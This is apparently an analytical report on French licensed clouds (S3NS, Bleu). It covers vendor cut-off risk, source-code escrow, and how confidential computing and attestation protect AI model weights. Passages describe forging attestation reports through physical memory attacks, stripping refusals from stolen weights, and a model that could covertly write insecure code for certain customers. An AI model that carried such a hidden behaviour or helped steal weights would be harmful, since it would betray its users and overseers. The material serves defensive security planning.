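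The United States has already used sanctions against individuals in this way. According to Theatrum Belli, it sanctioned Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, on 20 August 2025 for authorising arrest warrants against Benjamin Netanyahu and Yoav Gallant. American companies then suspended their digital services to him. Geraud de Lescazes confirmed that Guillou could not open a Gmail account, even for private use.

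A sanctioned person could also lose access to S3NS or Bleu without any action by the licensor. Thales, Orange and Capgemini do business in the United States and might drop such a customer to protect that business. An EU regulation can forbid European companies from complying with foreign sanctions that the European Commission has listed, but the Commission had not listed the sanctions against the court when the Assemblée nationale inquiry reported in July 2026. Even if it had, the regulation would not oblige Google to send updates.

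A commercial dispute would be less dramatic and is perhaps more likely. After the American company Broadcom bought VMware, whose software divides servers into virtual machines, European customers faced steep price rises and new licence terms. Henri d'Agrain, who heads an association of large French IT users, told the Assemblée nationale inquiry that all the association's members had been VMware customers. S3NS and Bleu could face similar pressure when their licences come up for renewal, because neither can replace its licensor quickly.

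### What fails first

A licensed cloud should not stop working immediately if its updates are cut off. Strubel told the Assemblée nationale inquiry that suppliers to a SecNumCloud service cannot interrupt it, because they play no part in its daily operation. He added that without updates, security would deteriorate quickly in any type of cloud.

| What stops | When trouble starts | Likely effect | What the operator can do |
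|---|---|---|---|
| Security fixes | Within days | Known flaws stay open | Block the attack another way or write its own fix |
| Certificates | At each expiry date | Connections or logins fail | Issue its own; change any built into the software |
| Licences | At the next check or renewal | Software refuses some functions, or the right to use it ends | Avoid remote checks; agree terms for a cut-off |
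| Spare parts | After months | Capacity slowly shrinks | Keep a stock |
| New hardware | After months or years | No growth and no newer AI chips | Run old machines for longer |

The first concern in a vendor cut-off is losing security fixes, but some would still be available. Much of a cloud consists of open-source software, whose developers publish their fixes for everyone. Limantour of Microsoft France told the Assemblée nationale inquiry that two thirds of Microsoft's cloud services are based on open-source software. S3NS or Bleu could take these fixes directly from the developers if it knew how to fit them into the licensor's version of the software.

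The licensor's own code would be a bigger problem, and Bleu may be more exposed than S3NS. Microsoft sells Windows and its server software worldwide. If it kept patching them for everyone except Bleu, attackers could compare each new version with the old one and find flaws that were still unpatched at Bleu. Google's control plane is not on general sale, so a fix installed only in Google's own cloud would reveal less to attackers.

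Certificates expire on fixed dates, and services that rely on them can fail if they aren't renewed. S3NS can renew most of its internal certificates itself, since ANSSI already requires it to use a European certificate authority. Public websites need certificates that browsers accept, and since March 2026 these have lasted 200 days at most. European authorities also issue them, but Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla decide which authorities their browsers trust.

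Certificates that the licensor builds into its software are harder to replace. Microsoft's 2011 certificates for Secure Boot, which checks a computer's startup software, began to expire in June 2026. Machines without the new certificates still start, but they can no longer receive some fixes for their startup software.

Software that depends on licence checks could fail suddenly. Azure Local, which runs Microsoft's cloud software on a customer's own machines, has to contact Microsoft at least every 30 days in its ordinary connected form. Otherwise, existing virtual machines keep running but customers cannot create new ones. Neither S3NS nor Bleu has said whether its software contains a similar check, though Strubel's statement that suppliers cannot interrupt the service suggests that S3NS's does not.

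An operator would have more time to deal with a hardware cut-off. If a cloud had 20,000 disks and 1.5% of them failed each year, it would need 300 replacements a year, which would fit in a storeroom. Graphics chips are harder to stockpile because they are expensive and soon out of date. New servers may also need drivers and host software that only the licensor's latest version contains, so losing software updates could limit which hardware the operator can use.

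### Requirement 19.6.d on operating autonomy

Requirement 19.6.d applies to non-EU companies, and companies they control, that help an operator provide its service. Each must guarantee the operator continuous "autonomie d'exploitation" (operating autonomy) or hold its own SecNumCloud qualification. ANSSI defines this autonomy as the operator's ability to keep providing the service with its own skills, or with services available from at least two other companies.

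The second option works for disks or network maintenance, which several companies can supply. Nobody but Google can supply new versions of Google's control plane, so S3NS has to rely on its own skills. The rule also doesn't require suppliers to come from different countries, so two American suppliers would satisfy it, even though one export control could stop both.

ANSSI does not specify how long the operator must be able to keep the service running or how secure it must remain, so a cloud that kept running while unpatched security flaws accumulated could still count as autonomous. The Assemblée nationale report concludes that SecNumCloud does not protect against the loss of updates to the underlying software, and that this is a particular problem for services such as S3NS.

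Geraud de Lescazes told the Assemblée nationale inquiry that SecNumCloud deals with a loss of technology by requiring a reversibility plan. In ANSSI's rules, however, reversibility means customers can recover all their data in a documented format or through a documented interface. This helps them leave a failing cloud but does not help the operator repair it. Customers can also end their contracts without penalty if the service loses its qualification, which could happen if a long cut-off left S3NS unable to keep its software secure.

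### How long a disconnected cloud could last

According to Geraud de Lescazes, Thales has publicly promised to keep S3NS running for twelve months if there is a problem with updates. He did not say what level of security the promise covers or mention a test.

Limantour told the Assemblée nationale inquiry that the risks of going without updates would become serious on a timescale of half-years. He argued that attackers usually have to exploit a chain of ten to twenty small weaknesses, and that a defender can stop them by blocking any one of them. He was speaking about data centres in general, not about Bleu. He also described Bleu as fully autonomous in running its service, supporting customers and billing them, but that does not mean it could repair Microsoft's code.

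Damien Lucas, chief executive of the French cloud company Scaleway, doubts that a cloud could go a year without fixes from its American partner. Scaleway makes 72 updates a day, or about 26,000 a year, and many of them concern security. Lucas told the Assemblée nationale inquiry that an operator promising to manage this must either have incredible technology or already know every flaw that will emerge over the year. Scaleway's *SecNumCloud* adds that customers would miss new functions and become less competitive.

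Scaleway competes with S3NS and is seeking the same qualification, so it has a reason to stress this weakness. Lucas also doesn't mention that an operator could repair new flaws itself. S3NS could do some of this because it has access to Google's source code and could still get open-source fixes. It is much less certain that S3NS could keep up for a year.

Limantour's estimate may already be too generous, even though he is right that a flaw in the code does not always give an attacker a way in. AI increasingly helps attackers find flaws and write code to exploit them, as Strubel told the Assemblée nationale inquiry. Chatelain also questioned whether an operator could maintain the best possible security for six months.

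The twelve months would more plausibly give customers time to move elsewhere than give them a year of normal service. An export control that stopped an American cloud from serving European banks would probably also end Bleu's updates, so banks that had kept Bleu as a fallback would have to start planning another move almost immediately.

Geraud de Lescazes said nobody could disconnect Google's air-gapped cloud. This is true of the running service, but its operator still has to bring in new software versions from Google without a network connection. AWS promises customers of its European sovereign cloud twelve months' notice before it ends a service. The Assemblée nationale report warns that such a clause might be invalid if it obstructed a presidential order.

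None of the witnesses described a test in which an operator had to manage without its licensor. Thales could run such a test using flaws that Google has already fixed. S3NS's engineers would receive a description of each flaw but not Google's fix, and an outside assessor would record how long their repair took and whether it broke anything else. Twenty such exercises would be better evidence that S3NS could manage without Google than a general promise that it could.

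### How source-code escrow works

Source-code escrow lets a customer maintain a program after its supplier stops doing so. It is most common where a business depends on a small software company that might go bankrupt. The supplier, the customer and an independent agent sign a contract, and the agent keeps a copy of the code. In a licensed cloud, the operator would be the customer.

The contract first lists what the licensor must deposit. Besides the source code, the operator would need build scripts, configuration files, automated tests, technical documents and a list of every outside tool and library, with exact versions.

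The licensor replaces the deposit at agreed intervals, often every quarter or at each major release, which is slow for a cloud. Thales counts five million updated components a year, so a quarterly deposit could be 1.25 million component updates behind the software in service. An operator should therefore ask for the source code of every version it installs.

Next, the escrow agent checks the deposit. A basic check confirms only that the files are complete and readable. In a thorough check, an engineer builds the program on a clean machine and runs it. The best check compares that build with the program the operator uses, which took Britain's Huawei centre eight years for eight products. Without this comparison, the operator might learn during a crisis that part of the code is missing.

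The contract also defines the events that trigger release of the code, typically bankruptcy, the end of support or a failure to repair serious faults. The operator notifies the agent, and the licensor usually has a week or two to object. If it objects, an arbitrator may have to decide. An operator whose cloud is under attack cannot wait that long, so the contract should require the agent to release the code automatically if updates stop for a set number of days.

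Many escrow agreements allow the operator to maintain its own copy of the released code but not to sell the program or develop a competing one. S3NS would need explicit permission to change the code, hire outside engineers to work on it and keep serving paying customers with the modified version.

Ordinary escrow can address a supplier's bankruptcy, but it does not address sanctions that forbid a working supplier from helping. US export rules can treat giving source code to a foreigner as an export, and can also cover code already abroad. An American escrow agent would probably refuse to release the code, and a European agent with business in the United States might hesitate. The operator is safer if it holds the code and the right to use it before any dispute begins.

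S3NS may already be in that position. Thales has access to Google's source code, and Geraud de Lescazes told the Assemblée nationale inquiry that S3NS could not have obtained its qualification without that access. A complete copy on S3NS's own machines would be better than escrow, but neither company has said whether S3NS has one, or whether S3NS's licence would let it modify and build the code after a cut-off.

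### Microsoft's Swiss repository and Google's promise

In April 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company would keep backup copies of its code in a secure repository in Switzerland. European partners would receive the legal right to use the code if a court made Microsoft suspend its services in Europe. Smith said Microsoft was already preparing for that possibility with its partners Bleu and Delos, and promised that the company would first fight the suspension in court.

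Switzerland is outside both the United States and the EU, so a US order would not directly bind a Swiss company, but it would still bind Microsoft. If Microsoft controls the repository, the US government could order it to withhold or delete the code. An independent Swiss agent with clear instructions to release the code would be much better protection, but the announcement did not name one.

The announcement also left out how often Microsoft would update the copies, which products they would cover and who would test them. A court-ordered suspension is also a narrow trigger, since an export control could stop updates to Bleu without suspending Microsoft's own cloud, and a commercial dispute might not involve a court. Bleu's contract may cover these cases, but its terms are not public. The commitment is useful evidence of Microsoft's intentions, but it does not show that Bleu could keep operating.

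Google has promised users of its own cloud that if it had to interrupt the service, it would give them access to its code so that those with enough engineers could carry on. Geraud de Lescazes admitted to the Assemblée nationale inquiry that this would not be simple. Most of these users have no data centre in which to run the code, so the promise would be more useful to S3NS than to them.

AWS's European sovereign cloud has a replica of the source code, and its engineers in Europe can install and maintain the software, according to AWS's witnesses. This goes further than an escrow deposit because the engineers already work with the code and would not have to learn it during a crisis. But AWS owns this cloud, and American orders to the parent company could extend to its subsidiary and staff.

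### What source code alone lacks

An operator with complete source code would still need the tools that turn it into working software. Google and Microsoft build their clouds with large internal systems that compile the code, run automated tests and package the results. Some of these tools are public, but others may depend on services inside the licensor's network. The operator should rebuild the cloud at least once without any connection to the licensor, because it would not discover such dependencies otherwise.

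S3NS also needs a signing key that its machines accept. If its servers loaded only software signed by Google, they would reject S3NS's own repairs. Google says the partner controls the roots of trust, which should allow S3NS to approve its own key. Google should not deposit its secret key with an escrow agent, because a thief could use it to sign software for any machine that still trusted it.

Cloud source code does not include the firmware of processors and graphics chips, and the chip makers might fall under the same export controls. An operator could keep the last firmware it received, but it could not fix newly discovered flaws in it.

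The shortage of engineers is probably the hardest to overcome. Geraud de Lescazes puts the cost of Google Cloud's research and development in the billions. S3NS has nearly 200 employees, and most of them may already be busy running the service. If Google normally repaired 500 serious flaws a year in the code S3NS uses, and S3NS's engineers needed two working weeks for each, the repairs would occupy about 22 people full time. That is a large but possible commitment for a company backed by Thales. The engineers would also have to find the flaws without Google's help, which could take far more effort than repairing them.

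AI could reduce this work by searching the code and drafting repairs, but a cut-off might also block American AI services. S3NS would do better to prepare with a model it can run on its own machines. Strubel told the Assemblée nationale inquiry that European developers could soon offer comparable tools for finding and repairing flaws.

### Escrow and the licensor's reach

Escrow protects mainly against blocking by the licensor, and only if the operator can maintain the code. It does not stop the licensor from reading or altering data. While the escrowed code is unused, the licensor's updates keep arriving with the same authority over the operator's machines and can still carry a backdoor.

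It can still strengthen the operator's position. S3NS can reject a suspicious update more easily if it can repair the underlying flaw itself. It could then take longer to inspect the update or insist on an explanation from Google without leaving customers exposed to the flaw. This benefit depends on S3NS practising such repairs during normal operations, since storing an untouched copy of the code is not enough.

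Once the source code was released from escrow, S3NS would write the new versions, so Google could no longer add hostile code through updates. Anything already hidden in the code would remain until someone found it. S3NS's engineers would also make mistakes in software they had not designed, and no second company would inspect their changes as S3NS now inspects Google's.

The deposit would be an attractive target for spies because it would hold the code, build instructions and documents in one organised collection, and they might use flaws found in it against the licensor's customers around the world. Midnight Blizzard's theft of Microsoft source code shows that state hackers want such material. An attacker who could alter the deposit might do even more harm, because the operator would install the altered code during an emergency, with little time to inspect it.

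The agent can reduce these risks by encrypting the deposit, keeping it offline and requiring several people to unlock it. The operator should separately store a fingerprint of each deposit to detect later changes. The operator also needs a second copy elsewhere, since an attacker planning to cut off a cloud could first destroy the code meant to keep it running.

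## Protecting model weights from the operator and the licensor

Stolen model weights work at once on any suitable machine, whereas building and running a cloud from stolen source code takes skilled engineers. A company that puts its own model on S3NS therefore has to consider theft by someone at either S3NS or Google.

A theft of model weights would be permanent. A customer can change a leaked password, and a software company can repair the flaws that thieves find in its code, but a stolen model keeps working even if its owner trains a better one. The thief can also retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. An alarm an hour after the theft is therefore much less useful for weights than for a login key.

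Which parties a model's owner needs protection from depends on who the owner is. If Google offered its closed Gemini models through S3NS, it would need protection only from S3NS, because Google writes the cloud software itself. The French company Mistral would need protection from both S3NS and Google, which is a competitor. An insurer that has trained a model on its claims records would also need protection from both, although Google has less reason to want the insurer's model.

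Open-weight models, which their developers publish for anyone to download, need no protection from copying, but their users still have to worry about somebody altering the models or blocking their use. An adapter that a customer has trained on private data needs as much secrecy as any closed model, even if the base model is public.

### Which models run in licensed and disconnected clouds

By late 2026 Google's closed Gemini models were available in disconnected installations, but the only models confirmed for S3NS were open-weight.

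| Cloud | Who runs it, and on whose software | Models | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3NS | Thales subsidiary, on Google's | Open-weight Gemma, Mistral and Llama | Customers can install them; closed models unconfirmed |
| Delos Cloud | SAP subsidiary, on Microsoft's | OpenAI's models | Planned for 2026; launch unconfirmed |
| Azure Local, disconnected | Customer, on Microsoft's | Mistral Medium 3.5, open-weight | Announced in July 2026 |
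| Google Distributed Cloud, air-gapped | Customer or partner, on Google's | Gemini, closed | Available |
| Outscale | French company, on its own | Mistral Medium, closed | Available |

At S3NS, customers install an open-weight model themselves on Google's container service. Patience reported in March 2026 that S3NS would add the foundations of Vertex AI, Google's managed AI platform, in the second half of the year. The catalogue would at first contain only open models, with Gemini following at an unspecified date. Wavestone expects the managed services for generative AI and agents to become gradually more complete by 2027. In a managed service, Google's program opens the file containing the weights, rather than the customer's own program.

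Mistral's closed models are not confirmed to be available at S3NS. Google Cloud lists Mistral as a partner of its dedicated cloud but doesn't name any models. Mistral AI's documentation page *Cloud* lists the outside clouds that offer its models, including Google's public Vertex AI and Outscale but not S3NS.

*Mistral relance la France dans la course à l'IA* (Lellouche, 2026) reported on 6 October that Mistral's newest large model, Mistral Large 4, has one trillion weights. Three weeks later, Mistral released its latest model for download, according to Euronews' *Mistral publie son dernier modèle d'IA* (2026). If that model is Large 4, S3NS's customers can host it, but it takes up 1,000 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight. Each of S3NS's groups of eight Nvidia H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of graphics memory, so the model would need two groups, or its weights would have to be rounded to 4 bits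 to fit into one.

Companies are already bringing AI applications to S3NS. The taxi company G7 is testing a voice agent for its drivers and an assistant for its staff, and plans to host both on PREMI3NS (Elgodjam, *G7 choisit le cloud SecNumCloud de S3NS*, 2026). On 4 December, IBM and S3NS announced that IBM's maintenance software, which includes AI functions, would also run on PREMI3NS. Le Monde Informatique's *IBM et S3NS renforcent leur partenariat autour du cloud de confiance* (2026) points out that running on a qualified host does not make an application qualified. The same applies to a program that serves a model, so the owner of the weights has to assess that program separately.

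A closed model does run on another SecNumCloud service, Outscale. The French government's digital directorate, DINUM, signed an agreement with Mistral to test its proprietary models on dedicated infrastructure at Outscale until June 2026 (DINUM, 2025). Outscale also sells access to Mistral Medium in its qualified environment. Mistral has to trust Outscale and the makers of the chips it uses, but no American company writes the control plane.

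The German plan would put the closed weights of American models in a licensed cloud. SAP (2025) and OpenAI announced OpenAI for Germany, a service due to run on Delos Cloud from 2026, and SAP planned to expand Delos to 4,000 GPUs for AI. Microsoft already hosts OpenAI's models in its own cloud, so Delos would be the new party that OpenAI has to trust. It is unconfirmed which models Bleu offers.

Patience (2026), in *Microsoft and Mistral Expand Ties. Sovereignty, or Just Optionality?*, reports that a July 2026 agreement makes Mistral Medium 3.5 available on Azure Local installations with no outside connection. StorageNewsletter (2026) describes the model as open-weight, so the agreement does not test whether a closed model would be safe there. Belfiore (2026), in *Non, la "souveraineté" vendue par Microsoft et Mistral n'est pas reconnue*, objects that the companies call the offer sovereign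 when it does not meet the French definition. Ducellier (2026), in *Microsoft intègre l'IA dans Azure en local*, finds that running AI on local Azure systems helps customers keep working in a crisis but leaves their exposure to American law unresolved.

Google has gone furthest with closed weights. In April 2025, Google Cloud announced that it would bring Gemini to customers' own sites with Nvidia's Blackwell chips and confidential computing. A year later, *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) announced a preview of the latest Gemini Flash models for customers with connected systems, and said that air-gapped customers already had support. Flash is the faster and cheaper line of Gemini models, so these customers do not necessarily get Google's strongest model.

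Cirrascale, an American hosting company, also offers Gemini on connected and air-gapped systems. Its chief executive, Dave Driggers, says in *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* that Cirrascale or the customer owns the hardware and that the model is the complete version. Google has placed valuable weights on machines it does not own, which suggests that it considers the remaining risk acceptable. But Google writes the software for these machines, an advantage that Mistral or an insurer would not have at S3NS.

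### The operator's powers over weights

Google Cloud says its dedicated cloud lets customers train and serve models while protecting their intellectual property. It also says local control of keys removes the risk from "external or unauthorized cloud administrators". Administrators at S3NS, the operator, are neither external nor unauthorised, so this promise does not cover them.

| Operator's power | What a dishonest employee could do | Does confidential computing help? |
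|---|---|---|
| Physical possession | Open a server and attach equipment to its memory | Only partly |
| Administration | Copy a virtual machine's memory from the host | Yes, this is its main purpose |
| Identity keys | Pose as the owner and request the decryption key | Yes, if the key server also demands proof of the software |
| Update gate | Install an altered version, or keep an old one with a known flaw | It reveals which version is running but cannot force an update |

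Some of these powers require several people to cooperate. ANSSI's rules on staff vetting, logging and access rights make it harder for one employee to misuse them unnoticed, but the company as a whole still has all four powers.

Wavestone lists encryption with customer-controlled keys among S3NS's safeguards, and says it guarantees that nobody gains unauthorised access to data. If the customer stores those keys in the cloud's own key-management service, however, they are held in software that Google writes and S3NS runs. A model owner that distrusts both companies has to keep the key to its weights elsewhere and find a way to release it only to a machine that neither company can inspect.

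### How confidential computing releases a key

Confidential computing is meant to hide a virtual machine's memory from the hypervisor. The insurer in the earlier example stores its encrypted model at S3NS and keeps the key on a server at its head office.

First, S3NS's software instructs the processor to start a protected virtual machine. A security component inside the processor creates a memory key that the hypervisor has no access to. It also computes a fingerprint, called a measurement (48 bytes long on AMD processors), of the first software loaded into the machine. In a strict design, each stage of start-up then measures the next before running it, so the final record covers the operating system, its settings and the program that serves the model.

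The program then creates a new public and secret key pair. It requests an attestation report from the processor, which contains the measurement, the processor's firmware version, a flag for whether debugging is on, and a fingerprint of the new public key. The processor signs the report with a key that its maker has certified. The graphics chip produces a similar report about its own firmware and operating mode.

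The program sends the reports to head office, where the insurer's key server checks the signatures and certificates, looks up the measurement on a list of approved software, and rejects machines that have outdated firmware or are in debugging mode. The server also checks that the report contains a random number it has just sent, so that no one can reuse an old report.

If everything matches, the server encrypts the weights key with the program's public key and sends it to S3NS. Only the program inside protected memory has the secret key that decrypts it. The program decrypts the weights there and sends them over an encrypted link to the graphics chip, which decrypts them into memory the host cannot read.

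Confidential computing prevents a hostile hypervisor from simply copying the weights as they load, but it does little against blocking. The hypervisor still decides when the virtual machine runs, so it can stop the machine or deny it processing time.

An H100 graphics chip blocks the host from accessing its memory but does not encrypt that memory. The direct links between H100s sharing a model are also unencrypted, although the newer Blackwell chips can encrypt such links. S3NS rents H100s in groups of eight, so someone with physical access could be better able to get at the model weights than the software description suggests.

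S3NS may not yet offer the whole arrangement. Patience listed protected virtual machines among the services awaiting qualification in the first half of 2026, and it is unconfirmed whether they include graphics chips. A protected processor with an ordinary graphics chip would leave the weights exposed on the graphics chip, where they are held most of the time.

### Whose signatures the owner still trusts

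AMD or Intel certifies the processor's signing key, and Nvidia certifies the graphics chip's. Each company also signs the firmware that produces the reports. If AMD signed a hostile version, the processor could issue a report that passed every check while the machine leaked its memory. The microcode flaw that Google's researchers found in 2024 would have let an attacker do something similar without AMD's help.

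Google says the local partner controls every cryptographic root of trust, but that cannot include these keys, because S3NS cannot replace them. An owner can trust AMD and Nvidia instead of Google, but all three are American companies. The change still has some value, because a chip maker sells the same firmware to customers around the world and does not normally know which of its chips holds the insurer's model.

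The licensor may also have code inside the protected machine. A cloud normally supplies the virtual firmware that starts each virtual machine, and this firmware can read the protected memory. If Google wrote the firmware, Google's code can still read that memory even though its hypervisor can't. The insurer needs to see the firmware's source code, or at least a measurement that someone it trusts has reproduced from that source.

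### An update from version A to version B

Suppose the insurer uses a managed service in which Google writes the program that serves the model. The insurer has approved version A, so its key server releases the key to any genuine machine whose measurement matches version A. Google then issues version B.

B needs two approvals. S3NS has to let it through quarantine and install it, and the insurer has to add B's measurement to its list.

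| Does S3NS install B? | Does the insurer approve B? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | B receives the key and runs the model |
| Yes | No | B starts without the key, so the model cannot load |
| No | Yes | A keeps running |
| No | No | A keeps running, including any flaw that B would have fixed |

If nobody approves B, the service is unaffected at first, because machines running A already have the weights in memory and new ones can still get the key. If A turns out to have a serious flaw, the insurer can remove it from its list, but this affects only machines that request the key afterwards. If S3NS restarted a different tenth of the insurer's machines each week for maintenance, the service would shrink by a tenth of its original size each week and stop after ten weeks. Until then, the machines not yet restarted would still be running the flawed version with the weights in memory.

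Leaving A on the list is also dangerous, because an S3NS administrator who knew about the flaw could start a fresh copy of A, let it collect the key and then exploit it. The insurer should therefore approve B, wait until its machines have moved to B, and then promptly remove A. To end the exposure at once, it has to shut down every machine that still runs A.

Google cannot use B to take the weights unless both S3NS and the insurer accept it. This protects the weights better than quarantine alone, provided the insurer has some basis for its decision. S3NS can read Google's source code, but the insurer probably cannot. If the insurer approves whatever S3NS installs, its approval adds a delay and a record but no second inspection.

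Compiling locally changes the measurement unless the build is reproducible. If S3NS builds B from source and its file differs from Google's only in a timestamp, a key server set to accept only Google's B will reject S3NS's, even though the two do the same thing.

If the insurer approved the measurement that S3NS reports, it would be trusting S3NS to have compiled the right code. With a reproducible build, Google, S3NS and an outside laboratory would all obtain the same measurement. The insurer would then not have to rely on any one of them, although someone would still have to read the source code.

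A simpler policy approves any version that carries a particular signature. The insurer then has no list to maintain, but whoever holds the signing key can write a program that receives the weights. Requiring signatures from both Google and S3NS would prevent either from doing this alone.

Most of Google's updates would not affect the list, because the hypervisor, the scheduler and the storage service are outside the protected machine and their versions do not change its measurement. An owner that supplies its own operating system and serving program can reduce the licensor's measured code to the virtual firmware, which should change much less often. This gives Mistral or the insurer a good reason to prefer a self-installed model to a managed one.

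### Gemini's weights and the operator's duties

If Gemini comes to S3NS, Google will own the weights and write the software versions allowed to decrypt them. It would presumably also want to hold the decryption key. Google could then shut down the model by having a key server in California refuse requests, a power it lacks over the rest of the cloud. This would fit badly with ANSSI's requirement that S3NS be able to run its service autonomously.

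A disconnected cloud cannot contact a distant key server, so the weights' owner has to either place a key server on site, in the operator's physical possession, or deliver a key tied to particular machines. Either way, someone has to carry in an approval for each new version. Switching off the power erases the readable weights from memory, but the encrypted file can stay on disk. Its safety then depends on how well the local key is protected.

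Sealed weights also conflict with S3NS's need to be able to inspect what enters its infrastructure, because Google would encrypt Gemini to stop S3NS from reading it. S3NS could inspect the serving program and leave the weights sealed, since nobody can reliably find hidden behaviour by reading the weights. It would still need to test the model's answers, because a model could harm certain customers by writing subtly insecure code for them, even if the serving program had no flaws.

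### ANSSI's position on confidential computing

ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) supports the technology as an extra layer of defence. The agency says it makes attacks from the host or other customers harder and reduces the amount of software the user has to trust.

ANSSI does not consider confidential computing secure enough against a hostile administrator who carries out targeted, active attacks. In that case, it advises users to avoid shared infrastructure run by a provider they cannot trust, and to use confidential computing on dedicated hardware instead. This is encouraging for an insurer that trusts S3NS to be honest but fears a mistake. However, ANSSI is in effect advising a weights owner that sees S3NS itself as a possible thief to use another host.

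ANSSI also concludes that confidential computing alone cannot secure an entire system or satisfy section 19.6 of SecNumCloud, which covers non-European law. An American company that ran its own cloud in Paris could not qualify just by encrypting customers' memory. S3NS has a local operator, separate infrastructure and controls on what crosses the boundary, so its qualification does not depend on this one technology.

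The practical criticisms matter just as much for weights. Confidential computing products lack security certifications, programs need hardening against attacks from the host, and little mature software ties the delivery of secrets to attestation. ANSSI wants the release of sensitive data to depend cryptographically on attestation, as in the insurer's example. It also asks providers to let users attest all the software and hardware they must trust. An owner of model weights could make this a condition of its contract with S3NS and refuse to upload them if any measured component remained unexplained.

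### Physical attacks on protected memory

In autumn 2025 university researchers published three attacks on confidential computing that require hands-on access to a server. They used inexpensive equipment.

| Attack | Access needed | Products affected | Makers' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, by researchers at KU Leuven and British universities | Control of the host and a device costing about $50 inside the server | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Intel and AMD treat physical attacks as outside the protection they offer |
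| WireTap, by Georgia Tech and Purdue University | Control of the host and equipment costing under $1,000 | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Intel gave the same answer |
| TEE.fail, by Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix | Control of the host and equipment costing under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 memory; indirectly, Nvidia's protected graphics chips | Intel and AMD again considered it out of scope, and AMD planned no fix; Nvidia pointed to physical security |

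SGX protects individual programs, while TDX and SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines. TEE.fail matters most for new AI servers because they use DDR5 memory and rely on the newer TDX and SEV-SNP.

WireTap and TEE.fail recovered keys that sign attestation reports. With such a key, an attacker can forge a genuine-looking report for an unprotected machine. The insurer's key server would find the expected measurement and a valid certificate, then send the weights key to a machine whose memory the attacker could read. TEE.fail extended the attack to Nvidia's chips, because the graphics chip's report is useful only if the owner can trust the processor that presents it.

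If the key server accepts any genuine AMD processor, an attacker may be able to use a key taken from a second-hand machine instead of opening the server that holds the model. The owner can prevent this by registering the individual processors the key server will accept, since attestation reports can identify them. The attacker would then need to get to one of those machines.

S3NS's technicians can physically reach the servers, but Google's engineers in California cannot. Confidential computing therefore protects better against the licensor than against the operator, as long as the licensor's code is not inside the protected machine. It stops an operator's administrator who has no physical access, but a technician and an administrator acting together would have all the access that physical attacks require.

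Locks, cameras, sealed server cases and a rule that nobody opens a machine alone can make such a theft difficult. The operator normally provides these measures, so they protect the owner of the weights much better from an employee than from the operator itself. An owner with enough bargaining power could install its own locked cage and send its own guards, but it would then have rebuilt part of a private data centre inside S3NS.

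### RAND's security levels

In May 2024 the American research organisation RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, in which Nevo and colleagues proposed five security levels. Each level describes the strongest attacker a developer should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker | Approximate budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | $1,000 |
| 2 | Skilled individual, or a professional looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
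| 3 | Criminal group or a dishonest insider | $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operation by a leading state's hackers | $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operation by the most capable states | $1 billion |

RAND recommended keeping few copies of the weights, limiting who can access them, and using confidential computing while the model runs. It judged that companies could not reach the fifth level without help from national security agencies. The SL5 Task Force, a group of specialists, has since worked on detailed requirements for that level.

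RAND's scale predates the physical attacks of 2025, which show that an attacker's budget is a poor guide to the threat when the attacker works in the data centre. An operator's technician with $1,000 of equipment has an amateur's budget but belongs at the third level because of their access. SecNumCloud does not use RAND's scale, so an owner cannot tell from S3NS's qualification which level it would get.

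Nevo and colleagues wrote mainly for developers protecting their own weights. In a licensed cloud, the security of the weights also depends on the operator, the licensor and the chip makers, and it is only as strong as the weakest of them. A developer that wants to withstand a state's hackers would have to examine all of them for every site that held a copy. It could instead offer a smaller or older model through the licensed cloud and keep its best weights in fewer places under its own control.
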